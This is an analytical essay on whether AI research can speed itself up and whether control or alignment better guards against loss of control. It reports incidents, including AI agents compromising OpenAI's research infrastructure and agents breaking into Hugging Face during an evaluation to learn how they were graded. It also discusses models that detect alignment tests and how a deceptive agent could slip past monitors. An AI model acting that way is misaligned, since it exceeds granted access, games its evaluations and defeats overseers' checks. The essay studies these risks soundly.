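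Some delays remain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company uses AI in its own work, describes two from last summer. In July, after AI agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks. In August, it moved work on its Astra model to more secure systems because the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Within a week, reinforcement learning on Astra-class models was using 59% less computing power, but other models had taken up about 85% of the difference, so the restrictions slowed Astra much more than training as a whole.

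### Amdahl's law

The 30-day software project that still took 20 days with instant coding is an example of Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the overall speedup is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). The table applies this formula to AI research.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Speedup if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI is instantaneous |
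|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A company that automates half of its research can at most double its speed, even if AI does that half instantly. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum from 10 times the original speed to 100 times. Automation could therefore seem disappointing for years and then speed up research greatly within a short time. If AI did all the work, people would no longer limit the pace.

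In their joint Asterisk essay, the two camps agree that automating part of AI research will speed up the whole process, but not dramatically, because something else becomes the bottleneck. They disagree about whether and when AI will automate the rest.

Anthropic has already run into such a bottleneck. According to its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company began producing code faster than people could review it. Claude now reviews proposed changes too, and Anthropic calculates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. So automation can partly relieve a bottleneck, but OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

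### When discoveries get harder

Full automation would not guarantee that progress speeds up, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists ask whether AI would add research effort more slowly than research gets harder. Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed number of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

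| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 24 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 7 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. Past data are a poor guide to *r* because companies were hiring researchers and buying chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much progress came from each.

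If *r* stayed above 1, the formula would allow any number of doublings before some fixed date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) finds that such runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics suggest. Such growth requires the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. With an *r* of 2, the tenth doubling would take about 16 days. A company that needed three months to train each new generation of AI researchers could not keep up that pace unless every generation brought several doublings.

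Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity at a finite date. That possibility is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which doubling times keep shrinking, as they do in Lifland's model. It is less reassuring about the next few years, because with an *r* of 2, software would become 32 times as efficient in under three years, which would be a shock even if growth slowed immediately afterwards.

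### Whether cleverness can replace computing power

AI systems that do research need chips both to think and to test their ideas. Suppose a company has 100 times as much research effort but the same number of chips, and that the two inputs are equally important. If the inputs are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (½ + ½/100), or about 2. The formula is again Amdahl's law, where computing power is the half that AI cannot speed up. If the elasticity is 1, research speeds up by a factor of √100, or 10.

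Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calls the shortage of computing power one of the strongest objections to runaway software progress, but concludes that there is a good chance the shortage would not prevent it. Cleverness may be able to replace some computing power, because more efficient algorithms reduce how much each experiment needs and a better researcher can learn more from a small experiment. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and a company may have to run the large experiment to find out.

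Estimates differ on how much faster researchers would have to work for AI progress as a whole to double. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed about 3.5 times. The safety research group Redwood Research guessed about five times in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and reported that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight.

Anthropic's estimate was far higher. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI, though the company suspected the true gain was somewhat lower. Anthropic said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about a 40-fold increase in staff output, going by the poll.

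The table's last column extends each estimate to researchers who work ten times as fast, assuming that every doubling of their speed multiplies progress by the same factor.

| Source | Researcher speed needed to double progress | Progress if researchers are 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 3.5 times | 3.6 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 2.7 times as fast |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 2.2 times as fast |
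| Anthropic | About 40 times | 1.5 times as fast |

These are judgements, and the groups do not define researchers' speed in exactly the same way. Redwood Research is very sceptical of Anthropic's figure. Anyone who accepts METR's October finding that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mainly because of AI, would be very sceptical too. If METR is right, either the company's researchers had become dozens of times faster, which nobody has suggested, or progress depends less on computing power than Anthropic thought in the spring.

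### What the companies measure

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026. By September, it was writing more than 90% of the company's code contributions, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), a report on Anthropic's investor prospectus. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

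Code volume greatly overstates how much more productive AI makes engineers. METR points out that AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person for the same task, and that people use it to write code they would not have written before, which may be only 5–20% as valuable. Suppose an engineer who used to write one page a day now produces 45. If the 44 extra pages are twice as long as necessary and a tenth as valuable, they are worth 2.2 of the old pages, and the engineer's useful output has roughly tripled. In 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code.

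The share of research work that AI leads is a more informative measure. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The increase over six months is more striking than the level. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, and people still supervised the work. If Claude did its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, then by Amdahl's law, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The 26% leaves out the help Claude gives with work that people lead, and it does not measure how important Claude's share of the work is.

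OpenAI instead measures effort. By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. But an agent's day of work may be worth much less than a researcher's. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that handles well-defined tasks, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

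The most valuable thing people still contribute is probably judgement about what to try next. Anthropic tested models' judgement on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showing them the work up to that point and asking what they would do. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, it would have preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion about 42% of the time. That would make Mythos Preview useful for advising researchers, but not yet for directing their work.

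Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls these releases patchy and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. The companies' internal evidence can also be thin. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged in February that its latest model could not easily replace entry-level researchers.

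Anthropic says in its prospectus that it may be about to cross its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. Investors can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, which makes this better evidence than a blog post, although a company selling shares also benefits from seeming close to a breakthrough. The warning is based on expectations about future models. Europa Press explains that Anthropic's measurements arrive late, so the company might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened.

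### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics shows how far research by AI can go when nobody has to wait for results from the outside world. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, including a version that a computer could check. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude followed in November.

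These results are evidence that AI can do more than carry out other people's plans. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in his October 2026 post "The Mathocalypse" that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, but this is less of a concern if AI can easily explore other ones.

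In parts of AI research, as in mathematics, a computer can score the answer. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast.

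Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, but their solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized production models.

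AI can therefore speed up research most where a test that takes little time and compute predicts results at full scale. A proof that passes the check is correct everywhere, but a training method that passes a small test may fail on a large model, and a model that passes every laboratory test may still fail with customers. METR's staff got weak results when they asked models to design new evaluations, which fits this pattern because no program could score the designs. Newer models do better.

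### What Narayanan and Kapoor claim

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement, even if possible, would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI systems lie outside the technology and "cannot be overcome by improving their technical design". They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

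The bottleneck on building such systems is the more doubtful part of this claim. In the Asterisk essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that strong AGI depends on a system's environment as well as the system itself, so a company could not develop it in a laboratory without feedback from real use. Forethought replies that although today's methods need huge amounts of data, an AI that was superhuman at AI research could invent a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, or fewer. The automated researchers could develop this method inside a data centre and collect the real-world examples afterwards.

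Companies still need outside data. Their spending on it has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, compared with tens of billions on computing power. This shows what present methods need, but it is weak evidence about what an automated researcher might invent. Forethought's reply is also incomplete, because a company would need some real-world tests to know that its new method worked outside the data centre. Those tests might be small, in which case the need for real-world feedback would delay progress but not prevent it.

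In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would be evidence against his view that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress. Cotra then asked him to imagine AI companies rapidly deferring to their own systems across broad areas, with AI leading teams, handling procurement and moving significant money. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

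The companies have not reached that point. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which systems to deploy, and Anthropic says it does not expect that it could safely let Claude build its successors without meaningful human oversight. But the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which is a move in the direction Cotra described.

### Would faster research speed up diffusion?

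The other half of the claim, about deployment, is more convincing. Suppose researchers take two years to develop a new AI method, developers take three more to turn it into dependable products, and firms take another 15 to reorganise around it. If AI made the research instantaneous, the process would take 18 years instead of 20. Faster research would bring more methods, but each would still have to pass through the later stages. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* also argues that these bottlenecks are structural and do not disappear when model development speeds up.

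Rapid research could even slow some adopters down. By the time a hospital has spent a year testing a model, three newer ones may have replaced it, and the test results may apply less well to each of them. Waymo has the same difficulty whenever it makes a major change to its software. A firm may also put off redesigning its work if it expects next year's AI to need a different design.

Anthropic largely agrees, noting that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election come sooner. It expects such bottlenecks to set the pace of change that most people experience, even if AI research runs as fast as its chips allow. Anthropic concedes this even though it thinks full self-improvement could arrive before most institutions are ready for it. Its position is close to Narayanan's claim that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

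Self-improvement would shorten diffusion much more if it produced AI that needed less from its users. In the same example, if the new systems were dependable enough to halve the time for both product development and reorganisation, the process would take nine years. Only two of the 11 years saved would come from faster research. The other nine would come from AI that was easier to build into products and to work with. A company that did research ten times as fast could get little of that saving if customers still had to catch its models' mistakes. A single model that learned a new job as a person does could provide most of the saving, even if it had taken years to develop.

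## From capability to power, and where control should sit

Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI that redesigned itself could become far more capable than anything its users had seen without necessarily becoming powerful. Their Knight Institute essay treats the fear of losing control as a causal chain in which rising capability gives AI systems power, and that power lets them escape human control. They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, which leaves those two steps as the places to intervene.

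Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent capability from turning into power by limiting what an AI system can access and do, however capable it is. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they try to prevent that power from leading to a loss of control. They work on alignment, hoping that a system able to overrule people will not try to.

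### People with AI, or AI alone

The essay defines power as the ability to change one's environment. A program that is very good at picking shares has almost no power until somebody gives it a trading account. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools. They conclude that an AI system should be compared with a person who also has AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than that person.

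"AI as Normal Technology" allows for exceptions such as chess, where a person with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. The paper attributes this to speed, which it argues matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast part and leave people in charge of the overall system.

This comparison is only weakly reassuring, because anyone who can copy an AI's answers is at least as capable as the AI, even if they contribute nothing themselves. Control depends on whether they would notice a bad answer. If they need AI for that, they have to be able to trust that AI, and a second copy of the same model may have the same faults. The essay suggests having simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones, which should work if the gap in capability is not too large.

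Even the AI Futures Project expects such methods to help while AI stays near human level, so a lot depends on how far AI can surpass people at tasks that bring power.

### Are people already close to the limit?

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. This is because they think both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which comes from chance and cannot be removed, and that people are already close to that limit.

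Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything forecasters know. A forecast of 70% will score 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 60% will score 0.22. With the same information, nobody can expect to score below 0.21. But an AI that read every local newspaper might discover that half of such candidates have a 90% chance and the other half 50%. Its average score would be 0.17. The limit therefore depends on how much a forecaster can find out. The AI Futures Project also points out that evolution did not select humans for good Brier scores.

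AI forecasters have caught up quickly. Metaculus compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score in each season, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
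| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's about 94% of the time. Human professionals still took the top four places in a ranking of individual people and bots, and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. Bots vary a lot in quality, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

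Other comparisons had similar results. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. On 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621.

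The evidence for stronger claims about AI forecasting is weaker. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, relays a startup founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, believes the account. But founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about them, and a bot can profit from mispriced bets without being good at geopolitics.

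The forecasting prediction has held so far, because AI has matched professional forecasters but not meaningfully outperformed them. For it to keep holding, AI would have to stop improving at about the level it has just reached. If the gap between bots and professionals stays near zero for several more seasons, that would be good evidence of a limit close to human performance. A clear lead for the bots would be good evidence against such a limit. Even at equal accuracy, bots could give a company more power than professionals could, since it can run a bot on thousands of questions every morning but could never hire enough professionals to do the same.

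The persuasion prediction is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, because some of its tests only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly.

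Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took a quiz that paid them for correct answers while they chatted with a persuader, either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. Claude was better at steering them towards right answers and also towards wrong ones, which cost them money. This counts only partly against the prediction, because the human persuaders were not trained professionals and the quiz takers thought they were helping themselves. Misleading someone about a fact is easier than getting them to do something they know is bad for them.

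In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that worked best also tended to make models less accurate. But the study measured stated opinions, which people can change without losing anything, so it does not test the prediction.

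### How an AI could gain power

The most familiar fear is that an AI will seize power, probably starting with computer networks. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to the Associated Press (2026). That summer, hundreds of OpenAI agents had got onto the internet during an evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

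Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see this and similar incidents primarily as security failures. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and that the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, likewise blames recent testing failures on faulty test environments, and says that cybersecurity standards from several years ago could have prevented them.

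Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They say they also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and therefore how soon it could become good at hacking. These concessions are substantial because their original plan relied on people deciding how much access an AI system gets. Here the agents gained access that nobody had meant to give them, inside a company that should have known how to stop them.

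Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control by handing power to AI, even if no AI ever rebelled. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people.

If a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a policy that halves wages costs it 40% of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to avoid that policy. If AI does most of the work and wages supply only 20% of revenue, the same policy costs it 10%. Kulveit and colleagues add that the process can reinforce itself. Those who grow rich from AI can use their money to shape laws and culture, and a company or country that keeps slower human decision-makers risks losing to rivals that don't.

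This argument is awkward for the normal technology view because it holds even if AI spreads slowly. Slow diffusion gives people more time to notice what is happening, but it does not remove the incentives to give up control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a natural check, since companies that give up too much control will have more accidents. That check weakens as AI becomes more dependable, because its errors are the main reason to keep people in charge. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, the share of changes reviewed by a human had already fallen from 89% to 68%.

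Pensioners are some evidence against the bleakest version of the argument. They do little paid work, yet governments try to win their support because they vote. But elections protect people only as long as officials and soldiers would refuse to help a government ignore the result, and AI might one day replace those officials and soldiers too. Narayanan and Kapoor share much of the concern. They think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline matter far more than the catastrophes in *AI 2027*, though they consider those three problems unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

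AI could also gain power by influencing the people who already have it, even without being exceptionally persuasive. An official who takes bad advice from a chatbot usually thinks it is good advice, so the prediction about persuading people against their interests offers little reassurance. AI can also reach far more people than a human fraudster, who can talk to only a few at a time. A model with a million users would find 100 victims even if it persuaded just one person in 10,000. If most of a government's staff consult the same model, a slight bias in its answers could affect more decisions than any single human adviser could.

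### Safety inside the model or around it

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because whether an action is harmful depends on its context. Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails to get into people's accounts. The attacker might use AI to collect personal details from social media, choose targets and write a convincing message to each one. A marketing department might ask for the same things. If the model receives only the request to write an email, it lacks the information to distinguish the attacker from the marketing department, because the harmful plan exists only in the attacker's own software.

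A model could judge better if it knew more about its users, but then it would hold private data that somebody could steal. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, secure operating systems and staff training. These already work against human attackers. They still see some value in alignment, which has made chatbots less offensive and deters casual wrongdoers.

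They would protect against a misbehaving AI in much the same way. An insurer that let an agent settle claims, for example, could borrow several methods from other branches of engineering.

| Method | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | Let the agent read only the claims on its own list, and never change bank details |
| Reversible actions | Hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it |
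| Monitoring | Have a second system flag unusual decisions for a person to check |
| Circuit breaker | Stop all payments automatically if the day's total passes a limit |

Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions a day, of which ten are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful decisions and 1% of the others. Staff then have to check about 109 decisions instead of 10,000, and one harmful decision a day gets through. If that decision is a payment that staff can still cancel, a customer's complaint may be enough to get it corrected. A second monitor that also missed 10% of harmful decisions would cut the failures to one every ten days, provided its misses were independent of the first monitor's.

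This arithmetic assumes that harmful decisions are accidents. An agent that wanted to get past the monitors would look for decisions that both of them miss, so the 90% detection rate, which the insurer measured on honest mistakes, would no longer mean much. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that a hostile superintelligence would break three simplifying assumptions that make ordinary cybersecurity work: people know for certain which parts of the system they can trust, no attacker will spend a government's resources on them, and hackers can't overturn the legal order that protects their victims.

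The phishing argument also gets weaker as agents take on longer tasks. A model that writes one email has too little context to identify it as phishing, but an agent told to increase sales might choose the targets, write the emails and log in to the accounts itself. It would have as much information about the plan as anyone, and whether it went ahead would depend partly on its values. Companies face the same problem with staff. A shop can limit how much a cashier could steal, but a finance director needs access to the money, so the company also has to find someone honest.

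Since the incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan have written that securing AI agents remains an unsolved problem and will need new research as agents improve. They still expect an extra dollar of company spending to achieve more on control than on alignment. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes alignment as one part of a broad set of defences. Both camps had already accepted in their joint Asterisk essay that nobody should rely on alignment alone.

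The case for control is strong for the agents that firms use today. An insurer can set spending limits for an agent now and check that they work, but it can't inspect a model's values. Values become more important as firms give agents work that requires wide access.

### What early trials can catch

Narayanan and Kapoor expect unsafe systems to fail while the stakes are still low. They argue that nobody would give a system important work before it had proved itself on small jobs. They apply this to the thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They respond that a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

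This argument is convincing for systems that take instructions too literally, because the fault shows up in small tasks as well as large ones. It is much less convincing for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only while people are testing it. "AI as Normal Technology" calls deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and notes that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to detect it.

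Recent tests suggest the problem is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model may consider that it is being tested without behaving differently, but in the worst case its suspicion could make a test almost useless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations in which it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test cases, only the other 40 could reveal the fault, and there is about a 67% chance that none of them would. If it suspected nothing in all 1,000, the chance of missing the fault would be less than one in 10,000. The worst case also assumes that the model is less suspicious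 in real use, because a model that always suspected a test would behave as well in use as it did in testing.

The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the agents misbehaved openly before they could do serious damage. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures to lead to redesign, and the response can be brief. OpenAI's July pause in reinforcement learning, for example, lasted only two weeks. Early failures are also evidence mainly about the systems that fail. If a model passes every trial, its developers can't tell from the results whether it is safe or just good at passing trials.

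In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

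People are safe mainly because models are not yet capable enough to be a serious threat, rather than because of either camp's preferred defence. Both camps expect models to become more capable. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace, given the right investment and policies. METR's review gives no reason to think control will keep pace by default.

### Is catastrophic misalignment "speculative"?

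Narayanan and Kapoor use an asteroid to explain what they mean by a "speculative" risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or not, and better measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could settle the question of catastrophic misalignment in a similar way, whereas the chance of nuclear war mostly depends on events that have not happened yet.

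The AI Futures Project considers this distinction incoherent. Someone with perfect foreknowledge would also give nuclear war a probability of either 0% or 100%, and unknown facts, such as a leader's secret plans, could settle that question. The difference is probably one of degree, because research can reveal more about how AI systems behave than about a war that nobody has decided to start.

Even if the distinction holds, it gives no reason to worry less. Astronomers were right to take the asteroid YR4 seriously while its risk was speculative, because a 2% chance of an impact justified finding out more. They could also observe the asteroid without changing its course. AI researchers may be losing that advantage, because a model may change its behaviour when its input looks like a test.

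## Dangers that do not wait for wide adoption

A criminal can use AI without retraining staff or satisfying a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in their 2026 reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their forecast that AI will take decades to change the economy therefore gives no reason to worry less about cyberattacks or biological weapons. The same is true of a runaway AI system, which could do damage before any firm had bought it.

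The argument about misuse in "AI as Normal Technology" depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given ability. If defenders gain more, spreading AI widely makes people safer. The balance may differ between computer security and biology.

### When both sides have the same tool

The best precedent for optimism is bug-finding software. A "fuzzer" feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years and that anyone could download them. They still came to be used mainly for defence, because developers have better access to their own systems than attackers do and the security industry paid for much of the work. Google has since added language models to its fuzzing tools, according to the Knight Institute essay.

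As a simplified example of how the balance can shift, suppose a program has 100 flaws. Developers and attackers search for them separately, each with the same chance *p* of finding any particular flaw. If developers fix every flaw they find, attackers can use only the flaws that they alone find, which is 100 × *p*(1 − *p*) on average.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws if both sides search | Usable flaws if only attackers search |
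|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

When attackers and defenders both search for flaws, better tools make the program less safe at first and much safer later. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's view that the transition will not be smooth. They recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The last column is closer to the position of the schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that they describe as poorly defended. An organisation that never looks for its own flaws becomes less safe with every improvement in AI.

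Developers often publish a fix before all their users receive it, but the example assumes that a fix protects everyone immediately. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an AI model could use published fixes for a popular browser to work out attacks on people still waiting for the update. The model was open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it privately. A published fix can therefore endanger people who have not yet installed it.

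A runaway AI would be harder to defend against than a human criminal with the same tools as everyone else, because a system that escaped from a laboratory before release might be better at finding flaws than any tool defenders had. If the escaped system found 90% of the flaws in the example and the developers' older tool found 50%, the system could use 45 of them, compared with nine if both sides had the newer system.

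### What happened to computer security in 2026

AI's hacking ability improved quickly this year. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke into a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so the public versions should be harder to misuse.

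Evidence of harm is more mixed. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) wrote in mid-September that attackers were using AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of their attacks. He had seen no increase in their use of previously unknown flaws, and suspected that old ones were still profitable enough. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the consultancy Booz Allen relays reports that suspected Chinese attackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August.

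"Black October" then brought a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. Nathan Lambert (2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*) had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos to everyone in April. On 30 October he largely stood by that view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He expected the software industry to need an expensive change in how it works.

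A wave of disclosures can be a sign that defence is working, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it. But it also shows how many serious flaws attackers could have found first. In the example, the number of usable flaws rises until *p* reaches 50%, and nobody knows whether real software has passed that point.

### The steps after information in biology

Kapoor and Narayanan apply similar reasoning to biological weapons. They accept that AI may make information easier to get, but an attacker would also need materials, specialised equipment and skills that people learn mostly through practice. Society can make those later steps harder, wherever the attacker got the information. Suppliers can screen orders for synthetic biology products, governments can track access to dangerous materials, and trusted experts can test these checks for gaps.

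Suppose an attack requires four steps, and an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of managing each. The chance of managing all four is one in 10,000. If AI makes the first step certain, the chance rises to one in 1,000. Better screening that cuts the chance of managing another step to one in 100 would bring the total back to one in 10,000. So Kapoor and Narayanan are right that the defence need not be in the model. But until somebody improves the screening, the attack is ten times more likely to succeed than it was before AI, and the chance rises further if AI can also teach some of the practical skills.

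The Knight Institute essay says bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online. This comparison is less convincing for a system that, unlike a web page, can answer follow-up questions.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly about safeguards. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Neither result measures how much the model would help someone without laboratory skills, which the argument about later steps depends on.

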